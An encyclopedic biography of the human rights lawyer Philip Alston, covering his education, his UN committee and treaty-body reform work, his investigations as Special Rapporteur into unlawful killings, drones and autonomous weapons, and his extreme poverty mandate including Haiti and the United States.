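# Philip Alston: human rights lawyer, NYU professor and UN Special Rapporteur

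## Education, university posts and the UN committee on economic and social rights

Philip Alston (born in Melbourne in 1950) is an Australian international lawyer and the John Norton Pomeroy Professor of Law at New York University (NYU). From 1991 to 1998 he chaired the United Nations committee that monitors economic and social rights, such as the rights to food, housing, health care, work and social security. He was later UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (killings that a state carries out or tolerates without lawful judicial process) from 2004 to 2010, and on extreme poverty from 2014 to 2020.

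The committee is a treaty body, a group of independent experts who check whether states comply with a particular human rights treaty. States that have joined the treaty nominate candidates, and the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 member states, elects the 18 members of Alston's committee. A state that ratifies the treaty is legally required to report at regular intervals, so the committee can demand a report and question the government about it, but it has no authority over states that have not joined.

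A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert who investigates and reports on one subject. The Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, has appointed rapporteurs since 2006, when it replaced the Commission on Human Rights. A rapporteur can write to any government, whatever treaties it has ratified, and can publish the findings. Much of the work depends on fact-finding visits to countries, which require the government's consent. Neither a committee nor a rapporteur can fine a government, order compensation or strike down a law. They rely on publicity and legal argument, and hope that ministers, judges or voters in the country will act on their findings.

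### From Melbourne to New York

Alston studied law and commerce at the University of Melbourne and completed his law degree (LLB) in 1972. In his interview for Young Australians in International Affairs' *Career Spotlight* (2018), he described the next few years as a process of elimination. He had an offer from a large law firm, but after friends who had started practice a year earlier told him what it was like, he returned to the law school to write a master's thesis. Before he finished it, Gareth Evans, then a lecturer at the law school, recommended him for a job as principal private secretary, in effect chief of staff, to a cabinet minister in Gough Whitlam's Labor government. He held the job for less than two years, until the Governor-General dismissed the government in November 1975. Alston had not much liked what he saw of politics, and he left for the University of California, Berkeley.

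Alston went to Berkeley to study environmental law, but the specialist in the subject was on sabbatical and the available course took an economic approach to pollution control that did not interest him. He turned to international law, writing an article on the regulation of toxic chemicals. He also enrolled in a class on international human rights in 1976, when Jimmy Carter was running for president partly on a promise to take human rights seriously. Berkeley awarded Alston a master's degree (LLM) that year and a JSD, the research doctorate in law, in 1980. Some accounts credit him with a doctorate from Harvard, where he first taught, but the *Philip Alston* page of the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which he founded at NYU, lists the JSD as from California.

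Alston spent six months with human rights groups in Europe on a fellowship. In Geneva, the UN's human rights program offered him a temporary job because of his academic writing. He was a UN official for six years before moving to Harvard in August 1984, so he started in about 1978. He told Young Australians in International Affairs that he left because he wanted to be more of an advocate than an official could be.

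The Harvard professor Clyde Ferguson had invited Alston to help set up a human rights program. Ferguson died before Alston arrived, and Alston worked instead with Henry Steiner, who became the program's founder. After a year he took a job at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, part of Tufts University near Boston, but kept teaching at Harvard until 1989. The Governor-General of Australia's official honours record, *Officer (AO) in the General Division of the Order of Australia* (2021), lists him as senior legal adviser on children's rights to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, from 1986 to 1992. That period covered the last stage of drafting the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1989, and the first years of putting it into effect.

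In 1989 Alston returned to Australia as professor of law and founding director of the Centre for International and Public Law at the Australian National University in Canberra, where he stayed until 1995. He also spent three years as Discrimination Commissioner for the Australian Capital Territory, presumably in the same period. In 1996 he moved to the European University Institute in Florence and became editor-in-chief of the *European Journal of International Law*. He headed the institute's law department in 1997–98. He stepped down as editor in 2007, although his page at the NYU center still lists him in the post.

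Alston held a part-time appointment in NYU's global law program from 1998 to 2000, then joined the permanent faculty, where he has taught since. The Governor-General of Australia dates his professorship from 2001, but NYU Law's *Building a Center for Human Rights and Global Justice* (2002), an interview in the school's magazine, describes him as a new arrival in spring 2002.

In the 2002 interview, Alston described the center he had come to set up. He wanted it to address the human rights side of globalization, bring in economists, sociologists, anthropologists and development specialists, and above all produce research. He said it would be "very active", but that "activist" was not the right word. He credited activism with giving the human rights field its prominence and support, but he thought the field had reached a crossroads and, after September 11, 2001, needed stronger intellectual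 and institutional foundations, which scholarship would have to supply. The center would take one or two themes a year and explore each through a research seminar, a public conference and a volume of essays. He chose the World Bank for the first conference because he thought it was involved in all kinds of human rights questions but had no coherent policy on them. His reluctance to call the center "activist" seems slightly at odds with his reason for leaving the UN, though he was describing an institution and not himself.

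His best-known teaching work is the textbook *International Human Rights in Context* (1996), written with Steiner. He later continued it with Ryan Goodman as *International Human Rights*, and the latest edition is free online, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Philip Alston, JD, LLM*. The University of New South Wales gave him an honorary doctorate in 2017. He was appointed an Officer of the Order of Australia in 2021, though some biographies incorrectly say 2010. The Governor-General of Australia lists him in the June 2021 honours, for service to international human rights law and to legal education, and Melbourne Law School's *Alumni recognised in Queen's Birthday Honours list 2021* (2021) gives the same date.

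### How the committee reviews a state

Alston's committee monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The companion covenant on civil and political rights has always had its own expert committee, but the drafters of the economic covenant left monitoring to the Economic and Social Council. The Council relied on a working group until it created the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 1985. Because the Council created the committee, and not a treaty, its members had the advantage of being able to change their procedures fairly quickly.

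Pera Wells, an Australian diplomat in New York, suggested that Australia nominate Alston. The Council elected him, and his colleagues made him the committee's first rapporteur, the member responsible for its reports (a different job from Special Rapporteur). Just Security's *Philip Alston* dates his time as rapporteur from 1987 to 1990, while the Governor-General of Australia gives 1987 to 1991. The longer term fits his recollection that he served four years as rapporteur before he was elected chair in 1991.

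A review begins when a government sends in its report on how it is carrying out the covenant. Before the session, a small working group of members reads the report and material from UN agencies and non-governmental organizations, then sends the government written questions. A delegation comes to Geneva to answer the members' questions in person. In the mid-1990s this took three meetings per country. The committee then adopts "concluding observations", its written assessment of where the state is falling short and what it should do.

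According to Alston (1997), in *Effective functioning of bodies established pursuant to United Nations human rights instruments*, his committee pioneered the collective assessment in 1990. Until then, a review had ended with a few remarks by individual members, which sometimes contradicted one another. The committee for the civil and political covenant followed in 1992, and the committee on racial discrimination in 1993.

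His committee also began to review states that had sent no report. It gave the government ample notice, did its own research, and went ahead with the review if no report arrived. Alston wrote that in most of the cases the committee had taken up by 1997, the government then submitted a report that was years late. As chair, he was hardly a neutral judge of the method, but New Zealand's government later cited the practice as a model for the other committees.

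### General Comment No. 3

The committee reviews states one at a time, but in a general comment it explains to all of them how it interprets part of the treaty. A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does. It matters because committee members use that interpretation when they question governments and write their assessments, and national courts can use it too.

The most important early example is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990), on article 2(1) of the covenant. The article commits each state "to take steps", to the maximum of its available resources, towards achieving the covenant's rights "progressively", whereas the civil and political covenant requires states to respect and ensure its rights immediately. A government could therefore read the economic covenant as a promise to fulfil its rights at some indefinite future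 date. The wording also supported an old objection that these rights are policy goals and not law, because nobody can say exactly when a state has violated a right to housing or health, and poor states cannot afford to honour such rights.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted its answer on 14 December 1990. It began with the duties that apply whatever a state's resources. A state must guarantee the rights without discrimination immediately, and it must start taking steps within a reasonably short time after joining the treaty. Those steps must be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". To interpret this duty, the committee drew on the French text, in which the state undertakes to act, and the Spanish text, in which it undertakes to adopt measures.

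The committee accepted that no country could secure all these rights in a short time, and it described *progressive realization* as a necessary flexibility device. But because the covenant was meant to create obligations, the committee read the phrase as requiring governments to move towards the goal as quickly and effectively as possible. A government that deliberately cuts an existing entitlement, such as health care, therefore has to justify the cut against the whole range of covenant rights and show that it is making full use of its available resources.

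The *minimum core obligation* goes further, requiring every state to secure at least the minimum essential level of each right. The committee drew this conclusion from more than a decade of state reports, examined first by its predecessor and then by the committee itself. Where any significant number of people lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the state is on the face of it in breach. The committee reasoned that without this minimum, the covenant would lose most of its purpose. A government may argue that it is too poor to comply, but it must show that it made every effort to use all its available resources to meet these needs first.

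Even a state that proves its case must still monitor who is going without, draw up plans, and protect vulnerable people through relatively cheap targeted programs, including in a recession. "Available resources" also covers foreign assistance, and the committee held that states able to help others are obliged to do so.

The committee said that judges in many countries could immediately apply several of the covenant's provisions, including those on equal pay, trade unions and free primary education. It also said that the covenant favours neither socialism nor capitalism and is compatible with any economic system that is democratic and respects human rights.

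This reply deals with cost better than with vagueness. A government can no longer defend itself just by saying "we cannot afford it", because it has to prove that claim. But the committee put no figure on "any significant number" and did not define "essential", and because it considers a country's resources even when judging the minimum, the minimum can differ between countries. It also reserved the final decision on whether a state has taken all appropriate measures, though it cannot enforce that decision. Defenders of the approach can fairly answer that "fair trial" was not a precise term either until courts had spent generations applying it.

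The comment has no named drafter and the members adopted it together, so it is hard to establish how much of the text Alston wrote. He was rapporteur at the time and very probably helped draft it. The comment also cites a UNICEF study on protecting the vulnerable during economic adjustment, and he was advising UNICEF in those years, which suggests his involvement but does not prove it. In 2018, he told Young Australians in International Affairs that the chairmanship had been an opportunity "to shape the jurisprudence relating to social rights", but declined to list the developments he could claim credit for.

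### Three reports on reforming the treaty bodies

Alston himself wrote three reports on the treaty bodies as a system. In 1988 the committees' chairs, in a meeting he attended, recommended that the General Assembly ask one or two experts to study the system's future (United Nations, 1989). The Assembly and the Commission on Human Rights agreed, and the Secretary-General appointed Alston as independent expert. He reported in 1989, in 1993 for the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, and in 1997.

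States were joining the treaties and then not reporting. Alston (1993), in *Interim report on updated study by Mr. Philip Alston*, put the number of overdue reports at more than 1,000. In the final report he counted 714 for 1993 and 957 for the end of 1996, but these figures covered only the six main treaties. The earlier total probably also included the convention on apartheid, which had a dismal reporting record and whose operation the UN had since suspended. He also calculated how long each committee would need, at its existing pace, to review every overdue report if they all arrived at once.

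| Treaty | Overdue reports, 1993 | Overdue reports, 1996 | Years needed to review the 1996 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 65 | 115 | 7.6 |
| Civil and political rights | 83 | 114 | 7.6 |
| Racial discrimination | 342 | 401 | 24.3 |
| Discrimination against women | 127 | 189 | 21 |
| Torture | 38 | 67 | 6.7 |
| Rights of the child | 59 | 71 | 3.9 |

Alston's own committee had 45 meetings a year for considering reports. At three meetings each, 115 reports would need 345 meetings, or nearly eight years. The 24-year estimate for the racial discrimination committee is open to challenge. Ion Diaconu, a member of that committee, objected that a state could combine several late reports in a single document, so the true number was nearer 100. On that count, the backlog would take about six years.

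Diaconu's correction does not refute Alston's main point that the system could function only because so many states did not comply with it.

Alston divided the governments that had not reported into those that lacked the staff or expertise to write a report and those that had decided reporting would harm them more than staying silent. Reminders were useless in both cases. The civil and political rights committee had sent five states at least 20 reminders each over ten years or more. Alston wanted the first group to receive practical help in their own countries. The UN had just spent $143,800 on a five-day regional training course, when it could have sent a specialist to one country for a month for less than $15,000. For the second group, he wanted the other committees to review states without their reports, as his own committee already did.

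Alston opposed giving up on universal membership of human rights treaties. Another specialist, Anne Bayefsky, had argued that the UN was securing ratifications by supervising states laxly, and had proposed expelling those that did not meet minimum requirements. Alston replied that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had 187 parties and one of the most demanding committees.

He saw four ways forward. States could do nothing, and end up with what he called a "costly charade". They could tell the committees to manage within existing budgets, which would mean interns processing reports and five minutes' speaking time per expert. They could pay for a much larger system, though he saw little sign that they would. Or they could combine parts of these approaches with changes to the structure, and here he made three proposals:

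- a single consolidated report from each state, covering all the treaties it has joined;
- tailored reports, in which a state answers a short list of questions about its own situation and no longer covers every article;
- fewer committees, perhaps only one or two, an idea he had first raised in 1989.

Few governments took part in the debate. Eight sent comments for the Secretary-General's first round of consultation, according to the United Nations (1998). Canada and Finland supported reviewing states that do not report, since otherwise a government could escape scrutiny by breaking the rules. Israel saw no established legal basis for such reviews and thought it wrong to rest a whole review on non-governmental sources. Only Cuba and New Zealand replied in the second round, according to the United Nations' *Effective functioning of human rights mechanisms* (2000). New Zealand broadly favoured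 reform. Cuba opposed consolidated reports because each committee's special competence would be lost, and Diaconu also thought them impractical. No one commented on merging the committees in that round.

The smaller proposals did better, and by 1997 Alston could list many from his earlier reports that the UN had put into effect, including written questions in advance, more meeting time and the use of information from all sources. It is less certain how far his reports caused these changes, since the committees were working on the same problems and he sat on one of them. The idea of tailored reports has also lasted. Under what the UN now calls the simplified reporting procedure, a committee sends its questions first and the state's answers serve as its report. The Geneva Academy, a research institute, counted 26 states that want every committee to offer the procedure.

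Alston's larger prediction, that the strain would force radical change within a decade, was wrong. In 2014 the General Assembly instead gave the committees 20 more weeks of meeting time to reduce their backlog, which the advocacy group ISHR (2021) calculated as a 30 per cent increase. Alston had also urged states not to set up separate bodies for migrant workers and for visits to places of detention, but they set up both. There are now ten treaty bodies, up from six when he wrote.

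## Investigating unlawful killings, drones and autonomous weapons, 2004–2010

In 2004 the Commission on Human Rights appointed Alston Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, a post that three others had held since 1982. The mandate covers killings that violate human rights law or international humanitarian law, which governs whom the parties to an armed conflict may attack and how. In practice, Alston dealt with shootings by police, deaths in custody, unlawful use of the death penalty, killings by soldiers, rebels and death squads, and governments' failure to prosecute the killers.

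### How an investigation ran

Most cases went no further than a letter in which Alston set out the alleged facts and the relevant law and asked the government for its account. Alston (2010) counted 523 such letters to 87 states between December 2004 and March 2009, concerning more than 6,250 people, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. About half received no reply, and only a quarter received a largely satisfactory one. Iran left 37 of 63 letters unanswered, and the United States 12 of 18. The UN still sent most letters by fax and could take nearly two years to publish them.

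Alston asked 53 governments to invite him. Fourteen requests led to visits, four governments agreed in principle to later dates, and 35 ignored him or never approved a visit. Requests to China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were among those still outstanding in March 2010. The countries he investigated in depth were therefore the more open ones, not necessarily those with the worst records.

A mission usually lasted 8 to 12 days. Alston admitted that nobody could write a meaningful report in that time, and said his reports depended on months of work before and after. He and researchers at NYU read the published material, consulted specialists and prepared lists of questions for officials. In the country he interviewed witnesses, victims' families, ministers and commanders. He then compared the government's explanations with the testimony and published his findings and recommendations.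 From 2006 he also followed up about two years after each visit to check what the government had done.

### The Philippines, 2007

Alston visited the Philippines from 12 to 21 February 2007. The government had been fighting the New People's Army, the armed wing of the Communist Party, for decades, but Alston was most concerned about victims who were not guerrillas. *Mission to Philippines* (Alston, 2008) describes them as trade unionists, land reform campaigners, human rights workers and other left-wing activists whom the killers appeared to have selected carefully.

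Counts of the activists killed in the Philippines since 2001 differed widely. Karapatan, a Filipino human rights group, listed 885 names, while a police task force was working on 116 cases. Alston attributed the low police figure to a narrow definition and doubts about some cases, but he gave no total of his own. He interviewed witnesses to 57 incidents involving 96 killings and received files on 271 deaths.

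Alston held the armed forces responsible for many of the killings. Officers regarded a wide range of legal organizations as fronts for the Communist Party. Alston accepted that the party did try to work through such groups, but he found that officials had little evidence against the organizations they named. He received a leaked military and police document from 2006, about 110 pages long, that listed hundreds of groups and individuals under the heading "order of battle", a term armies normally use for enemy units.

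He used testimony about the province of Nueva Ecija to reconstruct how such lists could lead to killings. About ten soldiers would move into a village hall, play sports with the residents and help with small projects. They then took a door-to-door census and used the answers to list activists and suspected rebels. They called in those listed for questioning, tortured those who did not cooperate, and added any new names. At public meetings they denounced local organizations as communist fronts and pressed the listed people to "surrender". Some of those who refused were killed. Before moving on, the soldiers set up a village checkpoint system to keep them informed. In the Cagayan Valley, further north, Alston found that intimidation too often escalated into killing, but killing did not seem fundamental to the strategy.

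A former commander confirmed most of this sequence but denied the torture and executions. He attributed the deaths to villagers avenging relatives whom the rebels had killed. Alston thought this explanation plausible on its face, but no witness had described any such revenge killings.

The military's main explanation was that the communists were purging their own ranks. The rebels had carried out large purges, but about 20 years earlier. The government also produced a list of 1,335 people whom the rebels had allegedly killed, but only 44 of Karapatan's 885 names were on it. Alston concluded that a supposedly captured plan for a new purge was probably fabricated. He also criticized the rebels, who killed civilians for giving information to the army and used "people's courts" that offered little or no judicial process.

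In Davao City, Alston investigated a different set of killings, in which men shot and stabbed street children and petty criminals in daylight without covering their faces. He took their confidence as strong evidence of official approval. The mayor, Rodrigo Duterte, who later became president, told Alston that he controlled the police but denied that a death squad existed. Alston wanted the national government to take away Duterte's control of the local police, according to UN News' *Philippines* (2007).

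The government had cooperated fully with the visit but disputed many of the findings. Two years later, Alston (2009) reported the following numbers in *Follow-up to country recommendations*, using the highest documented count for activists.

| Year | Killings of left-wing activists | Death squad killings in Davao City |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 220 | not given |
| 2007 | 94 | 116 |
| 2008 | 64 | 269 |

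The fall in activist killings shortly after Alston's visit is the best evidence that a rapporteur's visit can save lives. Alston believed that the government had sent the military an informal message. But pressure also came from a commission that President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo had set up in 2006, which had already implicated a general in numerous killings. Alston also found no change in counterinsurgency methods that would prevent a relapse, and no court had convicted a serving soldier of killing an activist. The government replied that it would not "force quick convictions" to announce achievements.

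The Supreme Court did more than the government. It created the writ of amparo, a court order protecting people whose life or liberty is under threat. By January 2009, courts had granted it fully or partly in 6 of 26 decided cases. In Davao, Duterte gave up control of a local police task force in March 2009, as the national human rights commission began to investigate the killings.

Alston prepared follow-up reports on ten countries during his term, and fewer than half of the governments answered his requests for information. One of the two reports he presented in June 2010 was on Brazil. According to NYU Law's *Philip Alston files final reports as special rapporteur to the United Nations*, the Brazilian government had cooperated well and made some important reforms, but the police were still killing people at alarming rates. "Resistance" killings, which police record as the deaths of suspects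 who resisted arrest, had worsened in some areas.

### Targeted killing and the CIA

The United States allowed Alston to visit in 2008, but it had already denied that he had any authority over killings in its conflict with al-Qaeda. His predecessor, Asma Jahangir, had asked the US government to explain a missile strike that killed six men in a car in Yemen on 3 November 2002, and Alston continued the correspondence. The government argued that humanitarian law displaces human rights law in wartime and is outside the remit of the UN's human rights bodies. It also argued that each state may decide for itself whether an incident falls within the rapporteur's mandate.

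*Unlawful Killings during Armed Conflict*, a chapter in a collection of the rapporteurs' writings, reprints Alston's November 2006 reply. He pointed out that the International Court of Justice had found separate violations of human rights law and humanitarian law in a single case about the war in Congo. The Commission on Human Rights had also applied humanitarian law to Yugoslavia and Rwanda with its parent body's approval. His argument was the stronger one, because the United States had cited no authority for its position and had itself told the UN in 2005 that some human rights principles continue to apply in war.

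*Study on targeted killings* (Alston, 2010) defines a targeted killing as the intentional, premeditated killing of a chosen person by a state or an organized armed group that does not have that person in custody. In an armed conflict, it can be lawful if the target is a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. The attackers must also take precautions to spare other civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage.

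Outside armed conflict, human rights law requires a state to try less lethal means first, so a planned drone strike is almost never legal. A state might claim self-defence against an imminent attack, but Alston accepted this only where the threat left no time to deliberate, and even then killing a bystander would violate the right to life. He compared the self-defence argument to the "ticking bomb" defence of torture, in which a hypothetical emergency becomes a standing exception to the rule.

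In the passages that *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints, Alston treated a missile from a drone like a missile from a helicopter, which is lawful or unlawful depending on how the attacker uses it. He agreed that drones can watch a target for longer and strike more precisely than many other weapons. But a precise missile still kills the wrong person if the intelligence is wrong, and in Afghanistan he had found that even troops on the ground often relied on bad information. He also feared that commanders who could kill without risking their own forces would stretch the definition of a lawful target.

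The phrase that attracted most attention was his warning that operators working through screens, thousands of miles from the battlefield, might develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing. This was conjecture, as he gave no evidence of how drone crews behaved. He proposed a modest remedy of training to instil respect for humanitarian law in operators who had never been exposed to combat.

In *Rules for Drone Wars* (2010), an interview for Harper's, Alston explained that the laws of war allow an intelligence agency to carry out targeted killings if it follows the same rules as an army, including public legal justification and effective investigation of unlawful deaths. This differs slightly from Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010), which described him as accepting strikes only by regular armed forces. In his view, the CIA could not meet these rules because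 it would not even confirm that its program existed. He contrasted this with the US military, which had just published a report on its killing of 23 Afghan civilians and disciplined senior officers. CIA personnel also lacked a soldier's immunity, so a country where they killed someone could prosecute them for murder even if they had complied with the laws of war.

Alston asked states to disclose who may be killed, where and when they consider such killings lawful, what precautions they take, and what they do after an unlawful death. He also wanted them to publish the number of civilians killed, as The Nation's *UN Slams US Drone Killings* noted.

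The US government's public defence came mainly from a speech by Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. Koh argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and that it was also acting in self-defence. Alston objected that "associated forces" was undefined and that other governments could use the same reasoning to kill their own enemies abroad. Self-defence might justify using force on another state's territory, but it could not settle whether a particular person there was a lawful target.

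The US government made no substantive reply to the study. Anonymous officials told reporters that the strikes were legal and extremely precise, while CIA spokespersons refused to confirm any program but insisted that it had killed no more than 40 or 50 civilians. In *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Alston (2010) answered the objection that disclosure would expose intelligence sources. He argued that a government can publish its legal criteria, its general safeguards and the fact that it has compensated victims without revealing how it found a target. His answer is convincing for legal criteria and procedures but less complete on where killings may take place, because a foreign government that has secretly consented to strikes may not want them acknowledged.

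### The August 2010 report on technology

The same report, his last to the General Assembly, was mainly about technology. Alston complained that human rights organizations still used twentieth-century methods. They relied on long interviews, so the number of cases they could record depended on how many investigators they could afford and where governments would let them go. Massacres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in April and August 2009 had gone unreported for months.

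Alston also had hopes for crowdsourcing, in which many people report what they have seen. Ushahidi, a platform that Kenyans developed during the violence after their 2007 election, accepted reports by text message, email or web and plotted them on a map. Alston recognized that some reports would be false, that a repressive government might monitor the messages, and that areas with few phones would be underrepresented. He would not base a human rights report on crowdsourced material alone, but investigators could use it for leads or accept reports only from people they trusted. A pilot project in eastern Congo took the second approach by giving phones to village leaders.

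Satellite images could support witnesses whom a government would otherwise dismiss. Amnesty International had used pictures of villages in Darfur before and after their destruction. But the images were expensive, and clouds or delays could make them useless. Alston asked the UN human rights office to convene an expert group on these tools.

He thought human rights groups had neglected robotic weapons even more. Much of the information was confined to military laboratories and specialist journals, few human rights lawyers could follow the engineering, and the subject sounded like science fiction. Yet the number of US unmanned aircraft rose from fewer than 50 in 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2008.

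Almost all armed systems then in use kept a human "in the loop", meaning that a person chose the target and fired the weapon, even if by remote control. Military planners expected a shift to humans "on the loop", who would monitor a machine as it carried out decisions faster than they could. The technical step can be small, as with South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun, on trial at the border with North Korea from July 2010. It used heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software to find possible intruders, then alerted a distant operator, who could watch and speak to them before deciding whether to fire its machine gun. According to press accounts, the gun could also fire on its own, so keeping a human in the loop was the army's choice rather than a technical requirement.

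The first concern Alston listed was the lack of agreed definitions. Some people used "autonomous" for a machine capable of moral reasoning, while others used it for any device that acts without human control, which could include a thermometer. This meant governments could not negotiate about the same thing.

Assigning responsibility was harder. When a person fires by remote control, investigators can usually identify the operator and the commander. If a more automated weapon unlawfully kills civilians, the fault might lie with the programmer, the officer who approved the software, the commander, the manufacturer or a soldier who could have intervened but did not. Alston asked whether, in some cases, nobody might be accountable. Some unmanned systems also did not store the records investigators would need.

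He also doubted that the weapons were ready. The US military admitted that it had fielded some unmanned systems in Iraq and Afghanistan without first putting the usual reliability arrangements in place, accepting the risk to save soldiers' lives. Nobody had worked out how to test whether a machine could distinguish a fighter from a civilian or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Even trained soldiers often struggle with these judgments.

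Alston also argued that fatal errors would become more likely as one person oversaw more machines. He inferred this from research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled just two unmanned aircraft. The inference is reasonable but not exact, because a supervisor who only monitors aircraft has less to do than someone controlling them. The supervisor may, however, have only moments to notice a mistake.

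Alston presented the opposing view fairly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots could make better ethical decisions than soldiers because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge and do not need to shoot first to protect themselves. In his view, engineers could program robots to follow humanitarian law and the rules of engagement, and the robots could record what they did.

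Critics including Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow replied that this rested on unproven assumptions about how a machine could understand legal rules. People apply such rules using values and judgement that they cannot simply write into a program. Alston added that a robot without anger also lacks the sympathy and remorse that sometimes restrain soldiers. He also warned that governments might be tempted to start more wars if wars became cheaper and caused fewer military deaths. Arkin's comparison with real soldiers, who do commit atrocities, is still serious, and further testing could in principle settle whether machines do better. But even if machines broke the law less often, it would still be unclear who was responsible when they did.

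Alston asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. The group would consider safety standards at least as strict as those for comparable crewed weapons, testing before deployment, and recording systems that would allow investigations. He did not call for a ban, but left the group to consider whether fully automated killing should ever be permitted.

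His successor, Christof Heyns, went further in April 2013, calling on states to adopt national moratoria on testing, producing, transferring and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that UN talks among 128 countries ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked it, and will continue until 2028. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from arms producers including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding.

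## Investigating extreme poverty, 2014–2020

The president of the Human Rights Council appointed Alston Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights on 7 May 2014. According to NYU Law's *Philip Alston appointed Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, he was to study how discrimination affects the very poor and recommend ways for them to take part in decisions about their own lives. He served from June 2014 to April 2020. In that time he made 11 country visits and wrote 12 thematic reports on issues that span countries, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *UN Special Rapporteur on Extreme Poverty and Human Rights*.

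Alston told NYU Law that unlawful killings had been easier to investigate in one respect, "because you can generally count bodies" and identify a victim and a perpetrator. Poverty rarely has a single culprit, and many governments regard it as an economic problem unrelated to human rights law. Alston argued that poor people suffer almost every kind of human rights violation more severely than others do. He said even the right to vote is often meaningless to people who have no transport, time or energy to get to the polls. He could use this argument with governments that reject economic and social rights, since nearly all of them accept a right to vote or to a fair trial.

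In his first report to the Council, in 2015, he linked extreme poverty to extreme inequality, which he thought undermined human rights and perpetuated discrimination. He asked governments to commit to reducing extreme inequality, to recognize a right to social protection, and to use taxes and public spending to redistribute income. He also wanted human rights organizations to put redistribution at the centre of their work. No human rights treaty limits income inequality, so his argument depended on the harm inequality does to rights the treaties protect.

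### Cholera in Haiti

In 2016 Alston criticized the UN for refusing to compensate victims of cholera in Haiti. Peacekeepers from Nepal had brought the disease there in October 2010, when sewage from their base got into a river, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN is immune from suit in national courts, but a 1946 convention obliges it to offer some other way of settling private claims. Its Office of Legal Affairs had rejected the victims' claims, saying they raised political and policy questions. Alston considered them ordinary negligence claims. He argued that the UN could compensate people without giving up its immunity, and that if it refused, it could hardly hold governments to account. In October 2016 he called the refusal a "disgrace" and suggested that US pressure might explain the lawyers' advice.

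In August, after Alston sent the UN a draft of his report, a UN spokesman had already acknowledged that the organization had to do more about its own involvement in the outbreak. On 1 December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized to the Haitian people for the UN's role, and the UN sought $400 million to fight cholera and help the victims. Ban did not accept legal responsibility, and governments gave only a small part of the money. Alston had warned that denying responsibility would make the money harder to raise. He was not solely responsible for the apology, since the victims' lawyers had been pressing the UN for years.

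### The United States, December 2017

Alston toured the United States from 1 to 15 December 2017 at the government's invitation. He visited Los Angeles; San Francisco; Atlanta; Montgomery and rural Lowndes County, Alabama; Charleston, West Virginia; three places in Puerto Rico; and Washington, D.C. The United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, so *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2018) relied mainly on the civil and political rights that the country does recognize.

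Alston found that courts kept poor defendants in jail before trial because they could not pay bail, while wealthy defendants went home. States suspended the driving licences of people with unpaid fines, which left them unable to drive to work and earn the money they owed. Cities made public urination an offence, although about 1,800 homeless people on Skid Row in Los Angeles shared nine public toilets. More than 6 million people could not vote because of a criminal conviction. Many homes in Alabama and West Virginia have no public sewer, but officials in either state could not tell him how many.

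Alston described the overall policy of the previous five decades as neglectful at best, but thought the Trump administration's policies seemed designed to hurt the poorest. Congress had just passed $1.5 trillion in tax cuts, which mostly benefited the wealthy, and the administration was proposing to cut food stamps by 30 per cent over ten years. Officials told him that welfare fraud was widespread, but he asked repeatedly for statistics and received little convincing evidence. Government auditors had found an error rate of 3.66 per cent in food stamp payments, compared with 8 per cent in the Defense Department's travel pay.

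Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, later found that the cuts in Trump's first-term budget proposals went well beyond those earlier presidents had sought. But VOA noted that Alston's poverty figures were for 2016, before Trump took office, and Alston called the problem structural. He wrote that extreme poverty in such a rich country was "a political choice made by those in power". Oren Cass of the conservative Manhattan Institute said this was factually untrue and asked who had been in power, according to CLASP's *U.N. report details ‘extreme poverty’ in U.S., slams Trump policies*.

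Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, replied in a June 2018 letter to Senator Bernie Sanders. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that she accused Alston of purposely using misleading figures but did not specify which. That same week, the United States announced that it was leaving the Human Rights Council. Its officials in Geneva then put the number of Americans in extreme poverty at about 250,000, compared with Alston's figure of 18.5 million. Stein (2018), in *Trump administration claims only 250,000 Americans live in extreme poverty*, traced the competing figures to their sources.

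| Source of the estimate | Americans in deep or extreme poverty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, official measure | 18.5 million | Cash income below half the poverty line, or about $12,000 a year for a family of four |
| Census Bureau, supplemental measure | 15.7 million | Also includes benefits such as food stamps |
| Angus Deaton, from World Bank data | 5.3 million | Less than $4 a day per person, including government transfers |
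| Heritage Foundation, which the US government cited | 250,000 | Spending of less than $4 a day per person |

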